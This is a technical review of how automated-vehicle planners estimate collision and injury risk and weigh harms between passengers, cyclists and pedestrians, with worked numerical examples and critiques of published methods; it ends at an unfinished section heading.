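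*LexiSafe* (2026) describes a method that learns from recorded data, training on one objective at a time in order of priority. The researchers tested two orders in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. One put avoiding crashes before avoiding speed violations, the other reversed them, and both put task reward last. The learned behaviour followed the specified order in both cases. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary weighted method with crash weights from 10 to 5,000 and found that its results depended heavily on the weight.

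Ranking the objectives has an advantage over tuning by trial and error, and it puts safety above the task, as dangerous side effects require. But the designers still had to specify crashes and speed as the concerns to rank, so the ranking doesn't protect a passenger from sliding off her seat when the car stops in time to avoid a crash.

Engineers have found some omissions only after deployment. Automated cars in Boston, programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped for seagulls that would not move. Saisubramanian and colleagues report that the developers later added the knowledge that a car can edge forward to startle the birds and then drive on.

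## How can a planner predict injury before a collision happens?

A planner can take an injury into account only if its software can estimate that injury for each candidate trajectory before anything has happened. The usual method is a chain of calculations:

1. Predict where each road user will be at each moment.
2. Calculate the probability that the ego vehicle will hit them there.
3. Work out the speeds, the angle and which parts of the vehicles would meet.
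4. Calculate the delta-v for each vehicle.
5. Convert the delta-v into a probability of serious injury.

The planner multiplies the results of steps 2 and 5 to get the risk. Each step has to be simple, because the planner repeats them all for every trajectory, road user and time step, and Geisslinger's planner replans ten times a second. These steps cover only injuries from collisions, so a fall inside a braking shuttle needs a separate model.

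### From predicted positions to a collision probability

Geisslinger predicts each road user's movement with a neural network. Its inputs are up to two seconds of the road user's past positions, the recent movements of others nearby, and a map of the lanes. For every tenth of a second ahead, the network outputs the most likely position and a normal distribution around it. The collision probability is the share of that distribution that falls within the ego vehicle's outline. To account for the other vehicle's length, Geisslinger adds distributions for its front and rear to the one for its centre.

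A planner can also estimate collision probability by drawing random positions and headings for the other vehicle and counting how many would make it overlap the ego vehicle. In *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2025) object that this needs many samples and gives a slightly different answer each time. The same trajectory can meet a safety limit on one draw and break it on the next, which makes it hard for a solver to converge. Sampling can also miss a danger altogether. If the true collision probability is 1 in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 samples will contain no collision.

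Tolksdorf and colleagues instead cover each vehicle with overlapping circles and integrate over the positions and headings at which the circles touch. Because the circles cover more than the vehicle, the method never underestimates the collision probability, provided the predicted distribution is right. By their formula, three circles on a car 5 m long and 2.2 m wide stick out by up to 28 cm on each side, and two circles by up to 57 cm. Using more circles reduces the overestimate but slows the computation.

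*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses a method that needs less computation but can miss danger. The software first places the other road user at the most likely position and checks whether that road user's outline overlaps the car's. If it doesn't, the software sets the collision probability to zero. A cyclist predicted to pass 10 cm from the car therefore adds nothing to the calculated risk, although a small wobble would cause a collision.

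### From a collision to an injury

Geisslinger and colleagues calculate the delta-v of vehicle A in a collision with vehicle B as

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root gives the vehicles' relative speed. The fraction divides the change in velocity between them, with the lighter vehicle getting the larger share. The formula follows from conservation of momentum if the vehicles move on together after the impact. Real vehicles also rebound slightly, which increases the delta-v, and an off-centre impact makes them spin.

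The relative speed of two cars depends heavily on the angle at which they collide. If one car is travelling at 5 m/s and the other at 12 m/s, their relative speed is 7 m/s when the faster car runs into the back of the slower one, 13 m/s when they meet at right angles, and 17 m/s when they collide head-on.

A logistic curve, which rises from near 0 to near 1 in an S shape, then converts delta-v into the probability of a MAIS3+ injury:

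H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

Here c₀ sets the overall level of the probability, c₁ sets how quickly it rises with delta-v, and c_area adjusts it for the location of the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues use this form for two curves, one for people inside vehicles and one for unprotected road users, and base both on data from NHTSA's Crash Report Sampling System.

Geisslinger presents the fitted curves as graphs. Li and Okhrin, who adopted the formula, list values that may differ from the original fit: c₀ = 4.457, c₁ = 0.177, and c_area = 0.244 for a side impact or −0.431 for a rear impact. For a frontal impact, c_area is presumably zero. The values make sense only with delta-v in metres per second, because in kilometres per hour they would imply a 99% chance of serious injury in a frontal impact with a delta-v of 50 km/h.

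With these values, the chance of a serious injury in a frontal impact is 2.7% at a delta-v of 5 m/s, 6.4% at 10 m/s and 29% at 20 m/s. A small reduction in impact speed therefore prevents more injuries in a fast collision than in a slow one, at least up to about 25 m/s, where the curve is steepest.

Li and Okhrin list no separate values for unprotected road users. A curve for pedestrians appears in *HABIT* (2025), a benchmark that tests driving software on simulated encounters with pedestrians:

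P = 1 / (1 + e^(3.164 − 0.288v))

This uses the speed v at which the vehicle hits the pedestrian, in metres per second, instead of delta-v. The two are nearly equal because the car is much heavier than the pedestrian. A 1,500 kg car that hits a 75 kg person changes that person's velocity by about 95% of the impact speed.

### A worked example: being hit from behind

Suppose a 1,500 kg automated car has braked for a hazard and slowed to 5 m/s when a 2,000 kg car hits it from behind at 12 m/s. The relative speed is 7 m/s. The automated car's delta-v is 2,000/3,500 × 7 = 4.0 m/s, and the other car's is 3.0 m/s.

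If a motorcycle and rider weighing 300 kg together hit the automated car at the same speed instead, the car's delta-v is only 1.2 m/s and the motorcycle's is 5.8 m/s. The table applies Li and Okhrin's values to both collisions. The last column shows the same curve's value at a delta-v of zero.

| Person | Impact area | Delta-v (m/s) | Chance of MAIS3+ | Chance at zero delta-v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
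| In the automated car, hit by the other car | Rear | 4.0 | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| In the other car | Front | 3.0 | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| In the automated car, hit by the motorcycle | Rear | 1.2 | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| On the motorcycle | Front | 5.8 | 3.2% | 1.1% |

Much of the predicted risk in this example comes from a flaw in the curve. A logistic curve never reaches zero, so it predicts some injury risk even for a collision that changes nobody's velocity, when it should predict none. The error is large in a gentle rear impact such as the motorcycle collision, where about four-fifths of the predicted risk to the automated car's passenger would remain if there were no impact at all. Geisslinger recognises the flaw but expects it not to matter, since vehicles do not collide when both are at a standstill. A planner that used this curve would overestimate the danger of light bumps and might brake too gently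 in order to avoid them.

The figure for the motorcyclist is almost certainly too low, because it comes from the curve for people inside vehicles. The pedestrian curve in *HABIT* gives 18% at 5.8 m/s, which is six times as high. Neither curve describes a motorcyclist well, but the difference shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of curve.

The delta-v formula also treats the motorcycle and rider as one object. In the example, the motorcycle slows from 12 m/s to about 6 m/s when it hits the car. Nothing holds the rider to the seat, so they keep moving at close to 12 m/s until something stops them. If that is the back of the car, they hit it at up to 7 m/s. If they fly over the handlebars, they may slide to a stop on the road with few injuries, hit a lamp post at nearly full speed, or end up in front of another vehicle. The motorcycle's delta-v is the same in every case, so a planner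 cannot use it to tell them apart.

### Combining risks over time and across collisions

A trajectory has a separate risk at each time step, and the planner needs a single number. Geisslinger and colleagues take the maximum along the trajectory:

R = max over time of p(t) × H(t)

where p(t) is the probability of a collision at time t and H(t) is its severity.

A planner can take the maximum collision probability across time steps instead of adding the probabilities, because the risks at neighbouring steps overlap. If a cyclist is in the car's path at 1.0 seconds, they are probably still there at 1.1 seconds, so adding the two probabilities would count much of the same danger twice. Suppose the car drives beside a cyclist for two seconds, with a 2% chance of a collision at each of 20 steps. If the steps were independent, the total chance of a collision would be 33%. The maximum gives 2%, which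 is correct only if the same possible movements by the cyclist lead to a collision at every step.

The true value is somewhere in between, and the maximum does not account for how long people are exposed. Driving beside the cyclist for two seconds gets the same score as passing in half a second, although the cyclist is more likely to swerve round a pothole during the longer exposure. Geisslinger acknowledges that the maximum neglects independent risks from the same road user. He could not correct this because his prediction network gives a distribution for each time step but not how those distributions are related.

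To combine the ego vehicle's risks from collisions with different road users, Geisslinger and colleagues assume that they are independent:

R_total = 1 − (1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂) × …

If the ego vehicle's passenger has a 0.20% risk from the car ahead and a 0.15% risk from the car behind, the total is about 0.35%. The risks can be added because H is a probability. This would not make sense if severity were measured in units of energy. Geisslinger and colleagues use the formula only to check whether the ego vehicle's risk exceeds the maximum acceptable risk. The software has too little information about the other dangers facing other road users to run the same check for them.

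A planner that assumes collisions are independent misses chain reactions, in which one collision causes another. For example, a car may hit the automated car from behind and push it into a pedestrian at a crossing. The planner may have assigned the second collision almost no probability because its planned trajectory stopped short of the crossing.

The planner in *RACP* takes the maximum risk over all obstacles and over time. This keeps the worst single risk within the limit, but a trajectory past five pedestrians, with a 1% risk to each, scores the same as a trajectory past one pedestrian at the same risk.

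Combining the injuries in both vehicles raises a similar problem. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calculates the probability that a rear-end collision injures someone in at least one of the two cars as p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of injury in each car. For the two-car collision in the table, this gives 3.4%. The formula counts a crash once even if it injures people in both cars. This makes little difference at low speeds, but if each car had a 50% chance of injury, the formula would give 75%, while the expected number of cars with an injured person would be 1.

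### Other measures of severity

Some planners estimate severity without an injury curve. *RACP* uses the delta-v formula itself as the severity, so doubling the delta-v doubles the severity. On Li and Okhrin's frontal curve, however, raising the delta-v from 10 to 20 m/s makes a serious injury 4.5 times as likely. A planner that uses delta-v as the severity would therefore give too little weight to the fastest collisions.

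Other methods estimate severity from kinetic energy. In the method that Tolksdorf and colleagues published in January 2026, each pair of circles has its own severity formula, which multiplies an energy term by a weight. In their tests, the weight was 20 for a front-to-side collision, 5 for a frontal collision and 1 for the rest. They chose these values to demonstrate the method and did not fit them to injury records.

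This method averages severity over the other vehicle's possible speeds, which is better than calculating it from the most likely speed alone because injury risk rises more steeply as delta-v increases. Suppose a frontal collision is equally likely to have a delta-v of 5 or 25 m/s. The average chance of serious injury is 26%, but the chance at the average delta-v of 15 m/s is only 14%.

The energy term is less convincing. The energy available to crush two vehicles in a rear impact depends on the square of the difference between their speeds, but Tolksdorf and colleagues use the difference between the squares. For the rear impact at 12 and 5 m/s, this gives 119 instead of 49, overstating the energy by a factor of 2.4. The error also grows with speed, so a fixed weight cannot correct it at all speeds. A car at 30 m/s hitting one at 25 m/s would score nearly four times as high as a car at 10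 m/s hitting one at 5 m/s, although the delta-v is the same. The method does let engineers substitute other severity formulas, including an injury curve, though some would take longer to compute.

On a laptop, one risk estimate took 0.43 milliseconds with three circles per vehicle and 0.26 milliseconds with two. Calculating severity as well as collision probability added less than 0.01 milliseconds. Tolksdorf and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time planning, but that depends on how many estimates the planner needs. A planner that replans ten times a second has time for about 230 three-circle estimates, run one after another. If it looks two seconds ahead in steps of a tenth of a second, it can check 11 trajectories against one other road user. A sampling planner with hundreds of candidates would need parallel processing or a quicker first check.

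Research software can be much slower. TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, the open-source planner from Geisslinger's institute in Munich, takes about 48 hours to run 2,000 simulated scenarios on ten parallel threads with a graphics processor. That is more than 14 minutes per scenario on each thread, but this covers the whole evaluation, not just the risk calculation.

Crash records can supply more realistic weights for the point of impact. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) fitted logistic curves to collisions in which the front of one car hit the side of another. It divided the side into thirds and found that a hit on the middle third, where people sit, was more likely to cause a severe or fatal injury than a hit nearer the front or rear.

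Models of injury to people outside vehicles often use only the car's speed. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) gives separate models for cyclists and pedestrians, based on the severity that police recorded. The effect of speed was almost the same in both, with coefficients of 0.032 and 0.033 and standard errors of about a tenth of those values. These models suit collisions in which a car hits a cyclist, but they predict injury poorly when a motorcyclist runs into the back of a braking car, because the motorcycle's speed then matters more than the car's.

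Converting the injury probability into a severity score can also discard information. *EPSM* (2025), a metric for judging how dangerous perception errors are, divides severity into bands. A collision is classed as harmless to a pedestrian if the pedestrian's chance of death or serious injury is below 50%. A planner that used these bands literally would give a 49% chance of serious injury the same score as no injury.

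### Where the errors come from

Many minor collisions are never reported to the police, so crash records contain too few of the cases in which nobody was badly hurt. Suppose three of 1,000 low-speed collisions cause a serious injury, and drivers report only 300 of the collisions, including those three. The rate of serious injury calculated from the records would be 1%, when the true rate is 0.3%. Geisslinger's data come from police-reported crashes, so underreporting may be one reason his curve starts so high.

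MAIS3+ leaves out less serious injuries. Whiplash usually counts as minor on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, so a planner that minimises MAIS3+ ignores the most typical injury in a rear-end collision. Adding a curve for MAIS1+, which covers any injury, would help. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) presents such curves for frontal and rear-end collisions, based on NHTSA's work. Above a delta-v of 85 km/h, the rear-end curve gives any injury a lower probability than more severe injuries, which is impossible, so the researchers treat the curve as valid only up to that value.

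Different formulas can also give very different estimates. An older rule for frontal impacts, which *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019) describes as widely used, estimates the probability of severe injury as (Δv/71)⁴, with delta-v in mph. At 50 km/h it gives 3.7%, compared with 12% on Li and Okhrin's frontal curve. At 3 m/s, the delta-v of the striking car in the rear impact, it gives 0.008% instead of 1.9%. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of severe injury, but a planner's choice between a light bump and a risky swerve could depend on which formula its designers picked.

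Crash records also reflect which seats are usually occupied. In Geisslinger's first fit, an impact on the driver's side appeared worse than the same impact on the other side, because the driver's seat is occupied more often. He corrected this by treating both sides alike. That is reasonable for other people's cars, since the software can't tell where their occupants are sitting. But it ignores where a single passenger is sitting in the back of a robotaxi, which the vehicle could easily detect.

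Prediction errors affect estimates of severity as well as collision probability. Suppose the software predicts that the driver behind will hit the automated car at 12 m/s, but the driver brakes to 9 m/s first. The automated car's delta-v is then 2.3 m/s instead of 4.0. The software also has to estimate the other vehicle's mass. If it uses 2,000 kg for a loaded van that weighs 3,000 kg, it will calculate a delta-v of 4.0 m/s for the 12 m/s impact when the true value is 4.7.

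Geisslinger's risk model includes uncertainty about where other road users will go, but not about whether the sensors have detected them correctly or where the ego vehicle is. The predicted distributions also spread beyond the edge of the road, where a car could not drive. This leaves too little probability on the road, so the model underestimates the chance of a collision there.

### Leaving out age and sex

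Age and sex affect how badly a given impact injures someone, but Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately exclude them. Ethics committees and the law in many countries oppose distinguishing between people on these grounds. A vehicle can also measure speed, mass and angle much more easily than the age of someone in another car.

Leaving out age makes predictions less accurate for individuals, though not necessarily on average. In a hypothetical example, an impact seriously injures 2% of people under 65 and 6% of older people, who make up a fifth of the people in the crash records. A model without age predicts a 2.8% risk for everyone. Over many crashes with the same mix of people, it predicts the total number of serious injuries correctly, but it overestimates the risk to a younger person by 40% and underestimates the risk to an older person by more than half. In a shuttle at a retirement village,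 it would underestimate the risk to almost everyone.

An accurate injury model could protect frail people better by keeping the vehicle farther from them. The same information would also bias the planner towards hitting sturdier people. If women were more likely than men to suffer a serious injury in the same impact, a planner that used this difference would steer away from a woman and towards a man. Excluding sex from the model prevents this, but the planner then treats unequal risks as equal.

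Seat belt use also affects injury and is a less controversial input. *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios* (2024) lists restraints and occupant characteristics among the factors that determine injury, but bases its collision cost on impact energy for simplicity. A robotaxi can detect whether its passengers are wearing seat belts, so its planner could use a different injury curve for an unbelted passenger without judging the age or sex of anyone on the road.

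## How are harms to different people combined in one objective?

An injury model gives the planner a separate risk for each person near the car. A manoeuvre that lowers one person's risk may raise another's, so the planner needs a rule for trading these risks against each other when it chooses a trajectory. The planner built by Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp makes this trade-off explicit, with a separate term for each of several ideas of fairness.

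### Limits first, then a score

Before scoring anything, Geisslinger and colleagues screen the candidate trajectories by validity. The four levels are, from worst to best:

1. The vehicle cannot physically drive the trajectory.
2. The trajectory runs into something.
3. The trajectory exceeds the maximum acceptable risk.
4. The trajectory is valid.

Geisslinger's thesis tests the risk limit on a simulated country road, where the car comes up behind a slow scooter while trucks approach in the other lane. Without a limit, the car overtakes because the time it saves outweighs the added risk in the weighted sum, but with a limit of one in ten million, it stays behind the scooter. With a planning horizon of one second instead of two, the planner could not properly assess the risk of overtaking.

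A stricter risk limit does not always make driving safer. Geisslinger added various risk limits to a planner that otherwise ignored risk, and ran it through 2,000 simulated scenarios. The average risk was 108 in a million with no limit, 71 in a million with a limit of 100 in a million, and 86 in a million with a limit of one in a million. The strictest limit was probably so low that often no trajectory met it, and it then could not help the planner choose between them.

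### Four terms for sharing out risk

The risk part of the score has four terms. In the table, n is the number of road users, R is a person's risk and H is the severity of their injury if a collision happens.

| Term | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n | Average risk per road user |
| Equality | J_E = sum of \|Rᵢ − Rⱼ\| over all pairs / number of pairs | Average gap between two people's risks |
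| Worst-off | J_M = (largest H)^γ | Worst possible injury, however unlikely |
| Responsibility | J_R = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ | Risk to people who are responsible for the danger |

The exponent γ is at least 1. It shrinks the worst-off term, which would otherwise dwarf the others because it leaves out the usually small probability of a collision. The factor r runs from 0 for someone with no responsibility to just under 1. The planner adds the first three terms and subtracts the fourth:

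J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − (w_B / n)·J_R

In one preprint by Geisslinger and colleagues, the cost function repeats the total-risk term in place of the responsibility term, J_R. As printed, the two total-risk terms would cancel, and total risk would have no effect on the planner's choices. This is a misprint, since the text describes the responsibility term and an earlier version of the paper includes it in the formula.

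Dividing the last term by n is a correction from the thesis. Suppose there are five road users, and one of them, a pedestrian who has stepped out illegally, has r = 0.5. Raising her risk by 0.010 adds 0.002 to the average. Without the division, the last term would subtract 0.005, so the planner would improve its score by endangering her. With the division, the term subtracts only 0.001, so her safety counts half as much as it would without the term.

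Averaging also makes the planner slow down less for the same cyclist on a busier road. If a cyclist has a risk of 0.02 and the car's passenger has none, the total-risk term is 0.01. Adding eight cars that are in no danger lowers it to 0.002. The equality term shrinks by the same factor, but the penalty for delay stays the same. Geisslinger and colleagues divide by n to keep the terms on one scale however many people are present, which makes sense for comparing risks with each other but not for comparing them with delay.

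Geisslinger explains the mixture of terms by showing where each one fails alone:

- Minimising total risk favours a 50% chance of the worst possible injury to one person over a 50% chance of a moderate injury to each of two people.
- Equality favours certain and maximal injury to two people over a 10% chance of a slight injury to one of them.
- The worst-off term favours two certain moderate injuries over a 50% chance of a maximal injury to each person, because it ignores probability.

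To find weights, Geisslinger asked volunteers nine questions of this kind online, without mentioning cars. He excluded people who answered too quickly, which left 247. On average, their answers implied weights of 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst-off and 11.7% for equality. For about 81% of participants, some set of weights fitted all nine answers, compared with about 7% expected from random answers. The three terms therefore describe the participants' judgements fairly well. But individual weights varied widely, and the participants were mostly young, male and German, so the averages are a weak basis for a rule for everyone.

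### Equality can make someone worse off for nobody's benefit

Suppose the planner is choosing among three trajectories, and only a passenger and a cyclist are at risk. The last column is the sum of the total-risk and equality terms, each with a weight of 1.

| Trajectory | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Total-risk term | Equality term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.0200 | 0 | **0.0200** |
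| B | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.0175 | 0.0150 | 0.0325 |
| C | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.0150 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |

A scores better than B, although its total risk is higher. Many people would accept this because the cyclist, who is in more danger, is safer in A. But A also scores better than C, even though choosing A over C doubles the passenger's risk without changing the cyclist's.

Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. If equality were valuable in itself, harming the better-off without helping anyone else would be an improvement in one respect. A defender of equality can accept this and reply that other values usually outweigh that improvement. In the planner, whether the total-risk term outweighs it depends on the weights. Raising the safest person's risk by a small amount d adds d/n to the total-risk term and takes 2d/n off the equality term. Levelling down therefore lowers the overall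 score, which is an improvement, whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on total risk. This happens with equal weights but not with the survey's average weights, which give C a score of 0.0092 and A a score of 0.0107.

The responsibility discount can undo that protection. At the survey weights, if the safest person present is also responsible for the danger and has an r above about 0.56, raising that person's risk again improves the planner's objective, even after dividing by n.

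A designer could also discard any trajectory that, compared with another candidate, is worse for someone and better for nobody. That would remove A whenever C was available. Or the planner could add up the squares of the risks, which gives extra weight to people in the most danger without rewarding an increase in anyone's risk. This method ranks C first, then B, then A. Choosing between A and B would still depend on how much extra total risk is worth accepting to help the person in more danger.

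### What happened in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the ego vehicle's risk, and a standard one, which did not consider risk. They weighted the principles equally, except for responsibility, which they left out because the simulated road users follow fixed paths and never react to the ego vehicle. The scenarios came from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing planners, and include both recordings of real traffic and invented situations designed to be difficult.

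Geisslinger and colleagues compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ego vehicle's risks were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, while vulnerable road users' risks were clearly lower under the ethical one. They conclude that the ethical planner shifts risk from vulnerable road users to the ego vehicle, and that vulnerable road users gain more than the ego vehicle loses.

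The thesis repeats the test with the survey weights and adds planners that use only one principle. The table shows the total estimated severity of all simulated crashes, with each crash scored on a scale where 1 means a serious injury is certain. Geisslinger's figure for everyone outside the ego vehicle includes vulnerable road users, whom the table lists separately.

| Planner | Ego vehicle | Vulnerable road users | Others outside the ego vehicle | Total |
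|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | **14.90** |
| Equality only | 14.74 | **0.89** | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Ethical (survey weights) | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | **8.97** | 3.41 | **3.16** | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

Considering risk at all made the largest difference. Even the selfish planner roughly halved the total, because avoiding a crash usually protects both sides.

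Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 1.91. It increased harm to the ego vehicle by 0.51 and to other road users, mainly people in other vehicles, by 1.07. About two-thirds of the added harm fell on people who had not chosen to ride in the automated car, so the account of risk moving to the ego vehicle only partly describes the result.

Adding the fairness terms brought little benefit over minimising total risk alone. The planner that minimised only total risk caused slightly less harm overall than the one that included them, but 0.08 more to vulnerable road users. Using equality alone protected vulnerable road users best, but compared with the total-risk planner it raised the ego vehicle's harm by 5.42 and lowered everyone else's combined harm by only 0.08, which is close to levelling down. The worst-off principle did badly even for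 the people it should protect, because a planner that ignores probability may accept a likely injury to avoid an unlikely disaster.

These totals come from a small number of crashes, so differences of a few tenths may be due to chance. The fixed traffic also produces crashes that real drivers would avoid, such as a car slowly rear-ending the ego vehicle.

### Risk as other road users experience it

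Two people in the same collision can face different risks. A car door protects a driver better than a jacket protects a cyclist, and a driver who has watched a car for several seconds can predict its next move better than someone who has it in a blind spot. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that estimates the risk of each possible collision from both parties' perspectives.

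They overstate the gap when they write that Geisslinger's planner accounts for neither difference, because its injury model already assigns different severities to the two parties. Only the difference in information is new. The ego vehicle assumes that others expect it to follow its planned trajectory on average, but it has to estimate how uncertain they are.

Tolksdorf and colleagues compared three objectives:

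- The egoistic cost averages the ego vehicle's risk from each other road user.
- The altruistic cost averages each other road user's risk from the ego vehicle.
- The collective cost is the mean of the two.

Each cost covers the whole planning horizon, discounted over time, and the planner balances it against staying on its path at the desired speed. The collective cost is a form of total-risk minimisation with a different estimate of risk. It has no term for equality or for the worst-off person.

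The test used 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge and 65 recorded on a US motorway. The researchers set the other road users' uncertainty about the ego vehicle by hand to low, moderate or high. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the ego vehicle's risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner had the highest collective cost. It put the ego vehicle at much greater risk without consistently protecting others better than the collective planner did.

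At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left before an approaching vehicle arrived, while the collective and altruistic cars waited. At a merge, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when others could predict its behaviour well. Otherwise, it slowed down and took a larger gap further back.

On a real road, a startled motorcyclist may swerve, so a planner that avoids surprising people would be useful. The simulated road users in this experiment never reacted, so it could not show whether fewer surprises lead to fewer crashes. Tolksdorf and colleagues measured success mainly by the risk costs the planners were minimising, which gives the collective planner an advantage on the collective measure. They also used an energy-based severity model and only partly switched the speeds between the two perspectives, so most of the difference came from the uncertainty they had set by hand.

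### When no trajectory is guaranteed to be safe

Some planners minimise the probability of collision only when they cannot guarantee safety. *Safe and Non-Conservative Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Benciolini, Fink et al., 2024) describes a planner with three stages. It first computes an efficient trajectory that allows a small probability of collision. Before the car drives the first step, the planner checks whether it could still avoid every collision afterwards, provided other road users stay within assumed limits on their behaviour. If the check fails, the planner looks for a trajectory from the current position that is safe within the same limits. If none exists, it minimises the probability of collision.

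The last stage matters when another road user violates the planner's assumptions. In a recorded motorway scenario, traffic ahead stopped more suddenly than the assumptions allowed. The new planner braked and steered left, as several human drivers in the recording had done. An older planner braked in the middle of its lane, following a stored emergency plan that was safe only under the assumptions that had just failed. The new planner was also faster, averaging 10 milliseconds against 23, because it checks that a safe continuation exists without computing it. Benciolini and colleagues report two scenarios in detail, so their results illustrate the method but don't show how often it helps.

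Minimising the probability of collision treats a scraped bumper and a crushed cyclist alike, as Benciolini and colleagues point out. In their example, a collision with a 30% probability and a severity of 20% is less likely than one with a 40% probability and a severity of 10%, but its expected severity is higher (6% against 4%). They suggest replacing probability with a cost that includes severity, but did not test one. Using such a cost in this last stage would require deciding whose injuries count and by how much, as Geisslinger's objective does.

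### What can a small benefit outweigh?

In a weighted sum, any benefit can outweigh any harm if it is large enough or reaches enough people. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road where overtaking is illegal. They scored four trajectories from the perspectives of a policymaker who wants the car to stay in its lane, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants space and dislikes being followed. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind the cyclist scored lowest.

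The formula includes a factor that lowers the score if anyone is given too little weight. This factor did not help the cyclist, because the weights were already equal. The cyclist's score is an average over time, so a few seconds of danger have little effect on it in a long trajectory. Geisslinger's planner uses the highest risk at any moment, which does not fall when the trajectory is longer.

A limit prevents such trades once the risk passes a certain level. A strict priority order goes further by comparing trajectories on the most important concern first and considering the next one only if they tie. In an invented example, a shuttle with 30 standing passengers must brake for a cyclist. Braking hard removes the cyclist's risk but gives each passenger a small risk of a serious fall, while braking gently puts only the cyclist at risk. The table shows which manoeuvre each rule selects.

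| Rule | Cyclist 0.020, each passenger 0.001 | Cyclist 0.009, each passenger 0.001 | Cyclist 0.020, each passenger 0.011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total risk | Gentle | Gentle | Gentle |
| At most 0.010 per person, then lowest total | Hard | Gentle | Gentle |
| Lowest risk to the person in most danger, then lowest total | Hard | Hard | Hard |

In the first case, the passengers' risks add up to 0.030, so minimising the total favours them even though each passenger's risk is one twentieth of the cyclist's. The limit protects the cyclist in that case but not in the second, where the cyclist's risk is just within it. In the third case, neither manoeuvre meets the limit, so the planner chooses by total risk instead.

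The priority rule always protects the cyclist. In the third case, this means accepting 0.33 expected serious injuries among the passengers to avoid 0.02 for the cyclist, which few people would defend. Because two trajectories almost never have exactly the same risk, a strict order also leaves lower-ranked concerns with hardly any influence. If all risk ranked above travel time, the car would take an hour longer to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of injury. Allowing some slack avoids this, but it lets small benefits outweigh small risks again.

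Risk limits are sensitive to errors in the injury model. If the limit is 0.01, the planner rejects a trajectory whose true risk is 0.009 but whose estimated risk is 0.011, whereas the same error would change a weighted sum only slightly.

Combining the rules offsets some of their weaknesses. Geisslinger's planner uses a limit to exclude dangerous trajectories and a sum to choose among the rest. When no valid trajectory remains, it ranks risk above comfort and mobility. *Proactive Emergency Collision Avoidance for Automated Driving in Highway Scenarios* (2023) describes a motorway planner that caps the probability of collision and also minimises it in the objective, so the planner still works to reduce that probability once it is below the cap.

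More terms also mean more ways for the principles to conflict. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticise Geisslinger's planner on this ground. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary of the criticism, the planner takes some ethical principles out of context, and they can directly oppose each other. A weighted sum always produces an answer when principles conflict, but that answer depends on the weights, which the principles do not determine.

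### May the car favour its passengers?

Manufacturers have a commercial reason to favour passengers. According to a survey that Geisslinger cites, people agree that automated cars should minimise overall risk, but prefer to ride in cars that put their own safety first.

In his simulation, the selfish planner reduced harm to the ego vehicle by 0.51 units compared with the ethical planner, but increased harm to everyone else by 0.84 units. As a rough estimate, someone would have to count a passenger's injury as at least 1.6 times as important as a stranger's to prefer that result. The selfish planner also more than doubled the harm to vulnerable road users.

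One defence of favouring passengers is that people may otherwise refuse to use automated cars and keep driving themselves. If the cars are much safer than human drivers, a widely used car that slightly favours its passengers could prevent more injuries than a fair one that few people use. This depends on how many people would refuse, and survey answers about imagined crashes are weak evidence of that. If every manufacturer had to follow the same rule, buyers also couldn't switch to a competitor whose cars favoured passengers more.

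One argument against protecting passengers at pedestrians' expense is that passengers benefit from the trip and bring a heavy vehicle onto the road, while pedestrians do neither. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took a similar position in 2017, saying that those who take part in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who do not. It also prohibited offsetting victims against one another in an unavoidable accident, although it considered that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. Geisslinger takes the commission's position to support his total-risk term. The position supports lowering everyone's risk in advance more clearly than it supports choosing a victim once a crash is certain.

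The European Commission's expert group, which reported in 2020, treats such dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk. Geisslinger and colleagues report that the group calls for shared ethical principles and wants vulnerable road users to be protected about as well as other road users. That aim is hard to reconcile with a selfish planner, but it does not settle how much extra risk passengers should bear, because a cyclist is still easier to injure than a car passenger when the planner weights them equally. Giving both the same final risk would require the car to protect the cyclist more, and could bring back levelling down.

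### Should a rule-breaker's risk count for less?

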